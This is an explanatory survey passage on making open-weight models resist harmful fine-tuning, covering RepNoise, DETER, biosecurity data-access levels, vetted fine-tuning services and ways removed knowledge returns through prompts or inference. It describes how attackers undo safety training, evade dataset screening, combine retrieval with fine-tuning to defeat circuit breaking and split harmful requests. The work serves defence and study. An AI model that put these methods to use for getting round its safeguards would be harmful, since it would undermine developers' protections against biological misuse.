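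Henderson and colleagues tried this on a small BERT-style language model, a type often used to classify text. They wanted to stop people from adapting it to identify someone's gender, while keeping its ability to identify their profession. The method largely achieved both. But this was a small experiment with two clearly defined tasks, and simulating the attack took little compute because the model was small. This kind of defence also prepares a model only for attacks the defender thought to simulate.

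### Four conditions and how to test them

Besides resistance, stability and trainability, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* requires generalization, which means that the defence must work against harmful examples the defender never had. Each of the four conditions has a fairly simple test:

- Resistance: fine-tune the protected model on a large harmful dataset, at a wide range of attack strengths, and see whether its harmfulness rises above the defender's ceiling. A sensible ceiling is the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before anyone attacked it.
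- Stability: give the model standard exams before and after adding the protection. It should score about the same, and it should not have become more biased or easier to trick with prompts.
- Generalization: build the defence with one set of examples and attack with another. An easy version splits a single dataset in two. A harder one leaves a whole topic, such as animal abuse, out of the defence and attacks with that. Harder still, the defender uses toxic text and the attacker uses harmful questions and answers.
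- Trainability: fine-tune the protected and unprotected models on a harmless task that neither can do well at first, and compare how quickly they improve.

The paper considers a lower bar for resistance, under which a protected model only has to be less harmful than an unprotected one after the same attack. It accepts this as an early research goal but not as a defence. It also asks researchers to attack their own methods with full knowledge of how they work, and to publish the conditions under which the methods fail.

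These tests need harmful data, and a dataset shared for immunizing models could also help someone train a harmful one, especially if it comes with working attack code. The paper suggests keeping such datasets private, using data that is already public, or inventing toy domains that only simulate harm.

### Representation Noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to meet all four conditions in a large language model. They thought that meta-learning, the general name for the two-loop approach, was hard to interpret and might require too much compute at that scale. Their method, RepNoise, does not simulate an attacker.

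RepNoise is motivated by evidence that ordinary safety training leaves a model's harmful abilities in place and teaches it not to use them. If so, an attacker has little to teach the model and mostly needs to reverse that training. RepNoise therefore tries to damage the internal representations (the activations) that a harmful answer would depend on.

The training data come in pairs. For example, one question asks for tips on picking pockets, and the dataset contains both a helpful answer and a refusal. RepNoise minimises

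L = L_stability + α · L_noise − β · L_ascent

- L_stability is the ordinary prediction loss on the harmless text, including the refusals. Minimising it keeps the model fluent and well behaved.
- L_noise measures how far the model's activations on the harmful answers are from random noise. Minimising it makes the activations look more random.
- L_ascent is the prediction loss on the harmful answers. The minus sign means that training raises this loss, so the model becomes worse at producing those answers. Researchers call this gradient ascent, because it moves the parameters in the opposite direction from normal training.

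The coefficients α and β weight the last two terms, and were set to 1 and 0.001 in the main experiments. Rosati and colleagues also took the logarithm of L_ascent, which can otherwise grow large enough to dominate the other terms. They computed the noise and ascent terms at every layer and left out the words of the question, since the harmful and harmless examples share them.

The argument for the noise term comes from information theory. Let X be the input text, Z the activations and Y the output. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much the activations reveal about the text. Because the output depends on the text only through the activations,

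I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z)

Once a layer's activations have lost information, later layers cannot recover it. If the activations on harmful text were pure noise, they would contain no information about that text, and an attacker would have to rebuild the representations from scratch. L_ascent acts only on the output, so by itself it could leave plenty of information in earlier layers that an attacker could use.

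This argument does not fully match the method, because RepNoise compares a batch of activations with a batch of random numbers, and the two batches can look alike even if each activation still depends on its text. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether a text was harmful. The classifier's accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points lower for the version of RepNoise in the main experiments than for the original model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A version with a much stronger ascent term lowered the accuracy more clearly. RepNoise slowed the attacks, but it may not have done so by removing information.

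### Results by attack size

Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. They attacked the model by training it on examples from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers in 14 categories. Another model then scored the attacked model's answers to new questions on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). In the table, "mild" and "strong" refer to the lowest and highest of three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters.

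| Defence | Before attack | 1,000 examples, mild | 10,000 examples, mild | 10,000 examples, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| RepNoise without noise or layer-by-layer ascent | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Additional refusal training gave no protection. Gradient ascent with a stability term helped only against the smallest attack, while RepNoise remained effective in every column.

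In these tests the defender used the same examples as the attacker, which is the best case for a defence. RepNoise did almost as well, with scores at or below 0.14, when the researchers left whole categories of harm, such as crime or violence, out of the defender's examples and attacked with those categories.

The defended model's scores on standard exams fell by at most two points, and it learned five harmless tasks, such as turning a restaurant description into structured data, as well as the original did. But it became more cautious, and its rate of full compliance on harmless questions that merely sound dangerous fell from 88% to 71%. Harmless fine-tuning could also weaken the defence. After training on one of the five tasks, a small attack raised the harmfulness score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without that training.

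RepNoise failed against a stronger attack with the same 10,000 examples, which brought the score to 0.74, about where an unprotected model ends up. In some settings, going through the examples twice had the same effect. The main results come from a single random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), but the outcome varied between seeds. RepNoise withstood three passes through the data with one seed and failed within one pass with another.

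None of these attacks was large. At the reported batch size, 10,000 examples is about 1,250 training steps, whereas the filtered biology models of O'Brien and colleagues went through around 10,000 steps.

RepNoise also failed when the attacker's data came from a different dataset than the one used to build the defence. A defence built from BeaverTails made the model less resistant to mild training on toxic text, with a toxicity score of 0.63 compared with 0.40 for the unprotected model. Training the defended model on 100 examples from another collection of harmful questions raised its harmfulness score to 0.74, while 100 examples from BeaverTails left it at 0.06. When the defence also included 230 other examples from the new collection, the score after the attack was 0.01.

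This is a serious problem for a defender who wants to withhold a whole domain, because they would have to gather a sample that covers everything an attacker might use.

Another experiment supports the idea that the defence has to reach deep into the network. RepNoise gave no protection when Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten of the model's 32 layers while applying it. Freezing the last twelve made almost no difference. Oddly, freezing only the final layer left the model open to the larger attack, with a score of 0.67, even though that layer seems to be among the twelve. This may be another sign that the method is sensitive to small changes.

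### Tamper-resistant training, SOPHON and learning from feedback

Tamirisa and colleagues developed tamper-resistant training (TAR) for open-weight language models. As in Henderson's method, the defender repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker would and adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. SOPHON, which Deng and colleagues published in 2024, also simulates an attacker. It uses meta-learning to prevent people from fine-tuning image classifiers on restricted kinds of images. Image classifiers are easier to protect in one respect, because they have a fixed set of labels and the defender can directly measure whether an attack has succeeded.

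All of these methods assume that the attacker trains the model on examples of the desired output, but a model can also learn from feedback. In reinforcement learning, it tries different outputs and receives a score for each. In direct preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and an attacker could reverse the marks to favor the harmful answer. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* leaves such attacks out of its framework, and Rosati and colleagues list them as a critical subject for later work.

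To extend the approach to feedback, a defender would have to make a policy (a way of choosing what to do) hard to learn from a given reward. The domain would then be a kind of behaviour, such as deceiving users or exploiting errors in the reward, and the defender might have no text to represent it. But reward can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. A defence that makes a behaviour extremely rare might therefore hold up better against feedback than against worked examples, which show the model exactly what to do, though this is still a conjecture.

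### How the early methods have held up

Later evaluations have mostly been unfavourable. According to Glarou and Jaggi's summary of work by Qi and colleagues (2025), stronger fine-tuning can make tamper-resistant methods substantially less durable than first reported. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods, mainly on image models, and found that changing one part of the attacker's set-up often let a protected model relearn the harmful ability almost as well as an unprotected one.

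The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* includes tests of defences that act before, during and after fine-tuning. A defence designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. The results also depended on the model and on whether it had already received safety training, so a developer can't assume that a defence that worked on one model will work on another.

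These failures all occur because the defender commits to particular data and a particular kind of attack before the attacker chooses theirs. Simulating more kinds of attack should help, but each one takes computing time, and an attacker only needs to find one that the defender left out.

The claims made for recent methods are more modest. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* introduces BECON and describes it as slowing harmful fine-tuning, not preventing it. In tests on harmful instructions, BECON had a clear effect across several attack settings, but stronger resistance came with worse general performance. A developer would have to decide how much general performance to give up for a delay of uncertain length.

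### Suppressing a domain during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi moved the intervention earlier. Their method, DETER, first filters documents, then uses some of the removed ones to train the model against the withheld domain during pretraining.

With medicine again as the withheld domain, they ranked their web pages by medical content and removed the top 20%, measured in tokens. This cut was deliberately broad. On a test set, it caught 99% of the medical documents, but fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical. For the suppression, they used only the top 5%, which contains about half of the medical documents and is about 94% medical. The stricter cut matters because the model trains against these documents, so a harmless one included by mistake actively damages the model.

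Pretraining then alternates between two kinds of step:

1. The model takes 50 ordinary steps on the filtered text, learning to predict it.
2. It takes one suppression step on the medical text. This is plain gradient ascent, with a learning rate several times higher than usual.
3. The cycle repeats until the end of pretraining.

The largest model had 1.03 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, in batches of 327,680 tokens. That comes to about 63,000 ordinary steps and 1,250 suppression steps.

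DETER adds little computation, roughly one step in 50, or 2%. The increase in memory is larger, because training algorithms keep a running record of past gradients to smooth their updates, and DETER keeps separate records for ordinary training and suppression. This adds between a third and a half to the memory needed for the parameters and training records.

Keeping the records separate was important. In a 113-million-parameter model, sharing one record made suppression look far stronger at release, raising the loss on medical papers by 10.99 instead of 0.47. But it also raised the loss on biology by 25.60 instead of 0.57, and the model was no harder to retrain on medicine than the one with separate records.

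The table measures resistance as before, by how many million PubMed tokens a model needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss. The RMU column shows a filtered model that also went through unlearning after pretraining.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER ÷ filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 |
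| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 |

DETER's advantage, unlike RMU's, grows with model size. At the largest size, DETER did little harm to performance on other subjects, with a loss on general web text 0.01 above the unfiltered model's. It raised the loss on correct answers to biology exam questions by 0.59, somewhat more than filtering alone but much less than token removal.

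The 20-fold gain is still small in absolute terms. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so filtering alone failed after two or three steps and DETER after about 51. Those 51 steps used 2.09 million tokens, only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

As with token removal, the loss on PubMed is an imperfect measure here. At 521 million parameters, the filtered and DETER models were still much worse at medical questions than the unfiltered model when they reached the target, and the DETER model was the worse of the two. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the largest models to 16 million tokens. The DETER model remained worse than the filtered one at medical questions throughout, but by the end it did about as well as the model trained with token removal. DETER's greater resistance to the attack, compared with token removal, may therefore be temporary. Glarou and Jaggi suggest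 combining the two methods but have not yet tried it.

### Why acting during pretraining might work better

Gradient ascent has worked poorly on finished models, and one experiment suggests that this is because it is applied too late. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a filtered model of 521 million parameters after pretraining, using the same medical documents and a penalty to protect the model's other knowledge. An attacker then needed only about 5% more text than with filtering alone. When they mixed the suppression steps into pretraining, the attacker needed nearly 14 times as much.

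They tentatively suggest that suppression and ordinary pretraining complement each other, because suppression pushes the model away from medical predictions without specifying what it should predict instead, while pretraining keeps teaching it useful things about everything else. Gradient ascent gave a better balance between resistance and general ability than six objectives that were more prescriptive, such as imitating a smaller model that knew little medicine.

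Filtering probably helps for a similar reason. Without it, the model would learn medicine from the ordinary steps and then have to unlearn it in the suppression steps. In the smallest model, suppression still helped without filtering, but the two worked much better together. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that a larger model trained on unfiltered text might have enough capacity to do well on both kinds of step while keeping its medical knowledge.

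DETER doesn't seem to depend on starting before the model has learned anything. When Glarou and Jaggi began suppression 60% of the way through pretraining, with the same number of suppression steps, the models became harder to retrain, but their knowledge of biology suffered more damage. At 521 million parameters, the attacker needed 16 times as much text as with filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times when suppression began at the start. Glarou and Jaggi think that early in training a model may not yet represent medicine separately from other subjects, so suppressing medicine harms them too, and that larger models may reach this separation sooner.

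The alternation seems to matter most. After each suppression step, dozens of ordinary training steps can repair any damage to the model's other abilities. Over many rounds, the model might learn to handle other subjects without the features medicine needs, which would leave an attacker with fewer useful features to start from. When a developer suppresses a domain in a finished model, the rest of the network has already developed around that knowledge or closely related knowledge, and a brief correction may only hide it.

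Testing this explanation would require examining the models' internal representations, which Glarou and Jaggi leave for later work. A more practical experiment would be to continue pretraining a finished model on filtered text with suppression steps mixed in. If that worked, developers could protect existing models without paying for a second full pretraining run. If it failed, only developers who plan for the method before pretraining ends could use it, and they would need to test it on larger models and on hazardous subjects before relying on it.

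## Controlling who may train on a domain

A model that resists training on a domain does so no matter who trains it, even a vaccine laboratory with good reasons. A different approach is to authorize some people to train on the domain and keep others out. This requires controlling something needed for training, such as the data, the training service, or a version of the model that already contains knowledge of the domain.

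### Biosecurity data levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, early 2026) proposes controlling biological data, which it sorts into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it. These levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who would get access |
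|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Everyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | Users whose downloads the database logs and limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or escape detection | Users with an accredited identity |
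| BDL-3 | How contagious or harmful viruses from families likely to infect humans are, and how they resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Users who pass screening in advance |

BDL-1 includes plain genetic sequences. The higher levels mostly cover functional data, meaning laboratory measurements of what a virus or mutation actually does.

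The technical controls become stricter with each level. At BDL-1, a database would log who took what data and look for odd patterns, such as a sudden surge in downloads. BDL-2 adds hardware keys and hidden watermarks that help officials trace a leak. Some of these tools aren't ready, and Bloomfield and colleagues say it is still difficult to keep a watermark intact when someone edits the data.

At the top two levels, the data would stay inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing facility that runs researchers' code and returns only results that have passed a check. OpenSAFELY, in England, already handles health records this way. But exporting a model trained inside the facility could release what it learned from the data, so Bloomfield and colleagues would block the export of weights trained on the most hazardous data. They acknowledge that existing facilities are unproven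 for large AI training runs, which may need special computing clusters.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would apply only to newly created data. A scientist would classify a dataset before collecting it, a committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientist could appeal to an independent body. Private companies would also have to comply, whereas many earlier US rules on biological research applied only to institutions with government grants.

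### Support and objections

More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data around the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that they endorsed a framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues describe a more general endorsement of data controls. Some of the researchers may therefore not support these five levels.

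Supporters compare the idea to privacy rules, which already limit access to medical and genetic records. In Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the proposal, says of sensitive pathogen data, "We shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet." She thinks legitimate researchers should still have access. *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Pannu, puts the share of data that the levels would restrict at about 1%.

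Controls on training could also have the same problems as existing privacy controls. The US National Institutes of Health uses committees to decide who may see people's genetic data, and Bloomfield and colleagues report that these decisions can take months. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. The proposal includes guaranteed deadlines and independent appeals to avoid these problems, but they would need enough staff with the right expertise.

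Controls could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But sharing may matter most in the first days, before anyone has established that an outbreak is significant. An exemption that took effect automatically on the first reports of an unusual illness would help more than one that required a committee's decision.

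Small laboratories may be unable to afford to comply, because secure facilities with enough computing power for AI are expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want Congress to fund a shared platform for them. A companion article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), argues that governments should not exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations. For the rules to work, other countries with major laboratories would have to adopt similar ones, since open data crosses borders easily.

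### What Evo 2 and ESM3 left out

Some developers of biological sequence models have already voluntarily withheld training data. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Evo 2's developers trained it on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs but excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. *Protein Set Transformer* reports that the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed sequences from viruses and from select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most closely. Both exclusions roughly match BDL-1.

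The developers were worried about misuse and had fewer ways to prevent it than a chatbot maker has. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, points out that biological models can't recognize a user's intent or refuse a request. A developer who wants to release the weights can't rely on outside controls either, so the training data is one of the few things it can change.

The exclusions had a clear effect. Bloomfield and colleagues report that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses, and that ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when viral proteins were left out of its training data. ESM3-open lost little of its ability on other proteins. But the same review cites tests in which ESM3 could still reconstruct known hazardous proteins in a large fraction of attempts.

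Other developers have decided differently. *Protein Set Transformer* presents a model trained on viruses. Its developers judged the model to pose a low risk, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. They may well be right, but the case illustrates Bloomfield and colleagues' complaint that each developer currently makes these decisions alone.

### How much ability fine-tuning restored

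Filtering matters less if users can easily fine-tune the model on the excluded data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the excluded viruses. The model became better at predicting other sequences from human-infecting viruses and improved on a test involving variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, measured the cost of recovery in a seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. They compared the model's ranking of mutations in human viruses with laboratory results, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Fine-tuning raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164 and took 28.9 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, which would cost about $116 at $4 an hour.

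A correlation of 0.164 is close to the result for ESM-2, an older protein model trained without this filtering, but it is still weak. Wei and colleagues call it modest and don't think it shows a real-world threat. They also got 0.159 without fine-tuning Evo 2, by training a simple statistical model on its internal activations, and they take this as evidence that the filtered model already held some of the missing knowledge. That is probably partly true, but the same technique got about 0.10 from Llama, a language model that wasn't trained on genetic sequences. Much of the score therefore seems to come from the laboratory measurements used to train the statistical model.

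Neither study could compare the fine-tuned model with an Evo 2 trained on the viruses from the start, because no such model was available. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* makes this comparison for protein models and finds that fine-tuning brought the filtered models almost level with the unfiltered ones for less than $80. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in that study, notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly. Filtering is a poor justification by itself when fine-tuning can reverse most of its effect for so little money.

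The same experiments are more encouraging about controlling data. When the researchers filtered out only some viral families, the model got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the rest. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added data. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on some species quickly made it better at a close relative they had held back, but the improvement carried over poorly to a different genus, the next grouping above species. A model apparently needs data from a viral family, or something close to it, to become good at that family. If so, someone without the data would have trouble restoring the ability, however much computing time they could buy.

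Fine-tuning on harmless data can still restore part of the capability that filtering removed. In the protein study, researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. On a second benchmark, the same training closed only 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed well ahead, so having trained on viral data still gave it an advantage.

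A larger problem for the BDL proposal is that the data in these studies was already public. The rules would cover only new data, so they wouldn't have prevented any of this fine-tuning. Their value depends on functional data that laboratories have yet to produce. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that this data is especially important, because it is hard to predict from a genome alone how a virus will behave in a cell or an animal. But they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from public sequences, the framework would need revising.

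General-purpose models could further weaken the case for restricting data. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its models can generate new protein designs using only reasoning and code, without specialised biological models. Designing a protein that binds to a target is much simpler than designing a virus, and specialised models still helped choose which designs to test. But if broad scientific knowledge can replace some specialised data, restricting that data will achieve less than the experiments on sequence models suggest.

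### Fine-tuning services

A company that sells fine-tuning has more control than a database operator does, because it sees the customer's data before training, can test the model afterwards, and usually keeps the weights on its own servers.

The first check is to screen the dataset, which is easier than filtering a pretraining corpus because the dataset is much smaller. A large language model with written rules would be too expensive to run on a whole corpus but would cost very little to run on a few thousand training examples. Screening can catch most harmful examples, but *Virus* (2025) shows that an attacker can evade it.

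The provider therefore also needs to test the result. Someone who releases open weights can only hope that nobody trains the model below the chosen loss threshold for the withheld domain, while a service can check after every job:

1. Before selling any fine-tuning, the provider measures the original model's loss on a private sample from the withheld domain.
2. After each job, it measures the new model's loss on the same sample.
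3. If the loss has fallen below the threshold, or fallen by a suspicious amount, the provider holds the model back and has someone review the job.

This check looks at what the model learned, so it can work even when the training data seemed harmless. The comparison should be with the original model, so that it measures the total change over several jobs, even if each change is small. A lower loss can partly reflect the style of scientific papers, so it would be sensible to add a test of factual questions and to expect some false alarms from customers in neighbouring fields such as gene therapy.

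A provider that finds a problem can still refuse to serve the model, filter its answers more strictly, or apply unlearning again.

A provider that verifies its customers can make exceptions to a domain restriction, such as letting a vaccine laboratory train on virology papers while refusing an anonymous account with the same dataset. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, offers guidance on rating a tool's risk, judging whether a user is legitimate and verifying their identity. A fine-tuning service faces much the same decisions.

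OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already vet some users through trusted access programmes for advanced capabilities and monitor how accounts behave, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Their policies also prohibit using their tools for terrorism. These measures mainly govern what people do with a finished model. Extending them to training would mean approving a customer for particular domains and checking that each dataset stays within them.

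### A filtered model for the public and a full one for trusted users

A developer can also do the restricted training itself and control who may use the resulting model. Most people would get a model that never learned the withheld domain, while vetted scientists would get one that did. Roland and colleagues call separately trained models the gold standard for this kind of access control, but consider them too expensive at the scale of the largest models.

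*BioTIER* (2026) suggests excluding one set of topics, a tiny share of biomedical knowledge, from training data and refusing to discuss them with general users. Another set covers dual-use research, which could be included in access-controlled models for legitimate scientists. The public model would still cover ordinary biology, and the most dangerous material would be kept out of both the public and the access-controlled models.

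A cheaper way to make several versions is branching, in which the developer trains one model on filtered data, copies it, and fine-tunes each copy on a different restricted domain. Roland and colleagues' main experiment shows how much this could save. It used 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million for each of four restricted domains. Suppose a developer wants one general model and four others that each know one extra domain:

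- Five separate training runs: 5 × 16 billion + 4 × 40 million ≈ 80.2 billion tokens
- One run with four branches: 16 billion + 4 × 40 million ≈ 16.2 billion tokens

In practice, each branch also needs some general text so that the model doesn't forget other subjects while learning the new one. If the developer mixed in ten general tokens for every restricted one, a ratio chosen only for illustration, the total would rise to about 17.8 billion tokens, which is still less than a quarter of what separate runs would need.

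Serving several models also costs more, especially when only a few people use some of them. Roland and colleagues' removable modules avoid this expense because a provider can serve every customer from a single model.

Branching works because adding a domain to a model already trained on language and general science takes little computing, but this is equally true for an attacker. The developer's advantage is that it already has the withheld documents, collected and labelled, along with the general training text and people who know how to use both. An attacker may have to assemble all of this. In the protein study, where the data was public, the advantage almost disappeared.

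Restricted data and filtered models work better together because a filter forces an attacker to find the missing data, and access controls can make that data hard to find. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that good control over the data needed for harmful fine-tuning would make it less worrying to release models openly. Developers continue to do so. For example, Biohub (2026) made ESMC, a protein model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences, freely available in May 2026.

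Another option is to give trusted users a restricted database instead of a second model. Since a filtered model can still use information in its prompt, a provider could keep the withheld papers in a searchable collection and let the model consult them only for vetted scientists. This avoids extra training, and the provider can add a paper or withdraw someone's access immediately. The filtered model probably wouldn't match one trained on the subject, since a few papers in a prompt are a poor substitute for that training. The restriction also works only while the collection stays private, because anyone who obtained the papers could give them to an open-weight copy of the model.

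### What companies do now

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, and therefore the same knowledge, but trusted users get fewer restrictions. This is access control at inference time rather than during training.

The two arrangements differ in how much a breach exposes. Someone who gets past the safeguards on a shared model can use the restricted knowledge, and a thief who copies the weights gets all of it. Either attack on a filtered public model would expose much less. The developer would still have to protect the full version, but could keep it on fewer machines and serve it to fewer people.

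OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind may be closer to a tiered model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes it as better than regular GPT models at reasoning about molecules, genes and disease. OpenAI offers it to vetted developers and government partners working on biodefence. If its advantage comes from extra biology training, trusted users get knowledge that the public models lack. If it comes from tools or instructions, the difference is much like the one between Fable and Mythos.

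A company that uses a single set of weights has only one model to train, and it can quickly change a safeguard if it finds that ordinary biologists are getting poor answers. Correcting the same mistake in a filtered model requires more training.

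## How withheld knowledge can return

A model may end up using knowledge from a domain even if its developer kept that domain out of its weights and limited who can train on it later. Without anyone fine-tuning it on the domain, the model can read the missing facts in its prompt, work them out from related facts that the developer left in, or absorb them in later training from text that other models wrote.

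### Reading the missing facts

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that removing knowledge from a model can't stop it from using what a user puts in the prompt. Language models can learn an idea or a task from the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. A user can therefore describe the missing concept, and the model can behave as if it had already known it. They call this ununlearning, and the argument also applies to a model that never learned the subject.

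Their example is a model that knows a few simple facts about animals. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Suppose the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still knows about cats, size and stripes, so a user can explain that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. In symbols,

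M(x) ≈ M̂(prompt + x)

where M is the original model, M̂ is the model after the removal, and x is a question about tigers. With the right prompt, M̂ answers about as well as M did without one. The developer could prevent this by removing stripes too, but then the model would get worse at zebras.

The argument is purely conceptual and doesn't establish how long the prompt has to be. Defining a tiger takes four words, but explaining a branch of virology could take hundreds of papers, which someone would have to find.

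O'Brien and colleagues tested the easiest case, in which the user already has the right document. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 withheld papers. An expert should know each answer without help, while a non-expert should find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered the questions "closed-book", with no help, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well on the open-book test.

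This result was close to guaranteed, since the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract. It shows that the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models could still understand technical biology when they read it. Retrieval can therefore restore facts, and presumably any procedure that a document spells out. The test doesn't show whether a model can apply what it reads to a new problem.

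Other experiments suggest that skill is harder to restore this way, at least in small models. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models used medical terms when a prompt contained them, but almost always incorrectly. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a more extreme case, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They gave models trained on this old text examples of Python programs in the prompt and asked them to write new ones.

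Even with 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved only those that needed a single line of code or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, talkie saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Larger models did better, but progress was slow. Virology is also closer to ordinary biology than programming is to anything in a 1930 library, so a filtered biology model would probably learn more from its prompt than talkie did.

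O'Brien and colleagues also combined retrieval with fine-tuning, and none of the defences they tested withstood the combination. Fine-tuning was hardly necessary against models with only a filter, since the abstract alone was enough. The result matters more for a developer who adds a second safeguard to stop the model from using such documents. Circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining, prevented that use until the researchers also fine-tuned the model.

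### When the model does the searching

O'Brien and colleagues offer a natural reply to these results. If a search tool can find the dangerous document, a person can use the same tool to read it without the model, so the model adds little.

This argument is convincing for the open-book test, in which every question came with the one abstract that answered it. It is less convincing for AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a search engine. An agent in 2026 can run many searches, read the results and combine them into one answer. A person could in principle do the same, but might not have the time or be able to follow the papers. In that case, most of the agent's help would come from finding and combining information, which the test did not include.

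Filtering might still make an agent worse at this work. It takes some knowledge of a field to choose good search terms, notice that two papers contradict each other, or see that a published method leaves out a step. But an agent could start by learning the vocabulary from a review article.

A better test would use two capable models that differ only in whether the developer filtered their training data. Both would get the same search tool and the same harmless questions, each of which requires several papers to answer. Non-experts would try the questions with only a search engine. The gap between the two models would show how much protection filtering still provides, and comparing the filtered model with the non-experts would show how much help that model still gives. The *Deep Ignorance* models are too weak for this test.

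Whoever runs the search tool can limit this route. A company that serves a closed model can block certain documents and check what the agent reads and writes. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need this kind of content filtering even if unlearning becomes perfect. They expect filtering to have limits too, because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context, and a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

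With an open-weight model, the user can supply any search tool and nobody has to check the results. The remaining option is to restrict access to the documents, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for new data on pathogens, but this would not affect papers that are already public.

### Working out the missing facts

A model might also recover a fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer a hidden fact from many training examples, none of which reveals it. In their best-known experiment, the fact was a city's identity.

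1. They gave Paris a meaningless name, City 50337, and did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, using different numbers.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on the distances and compass directions between these cities and known ones. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. There were 5,045 examples for each hidden city.
3. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a near neighbour couldn't give the answer away, and added small errors to the distances.
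4. They then asked the model questions unlike any in its training, such as which city City 50337 was and what people commonly eat there.

A single distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance, from another known city, usually leaves two possible points, and a third shows which is correct. No single example identifies the city, so a filter that judged each document separately would have no basis for removing any of them.

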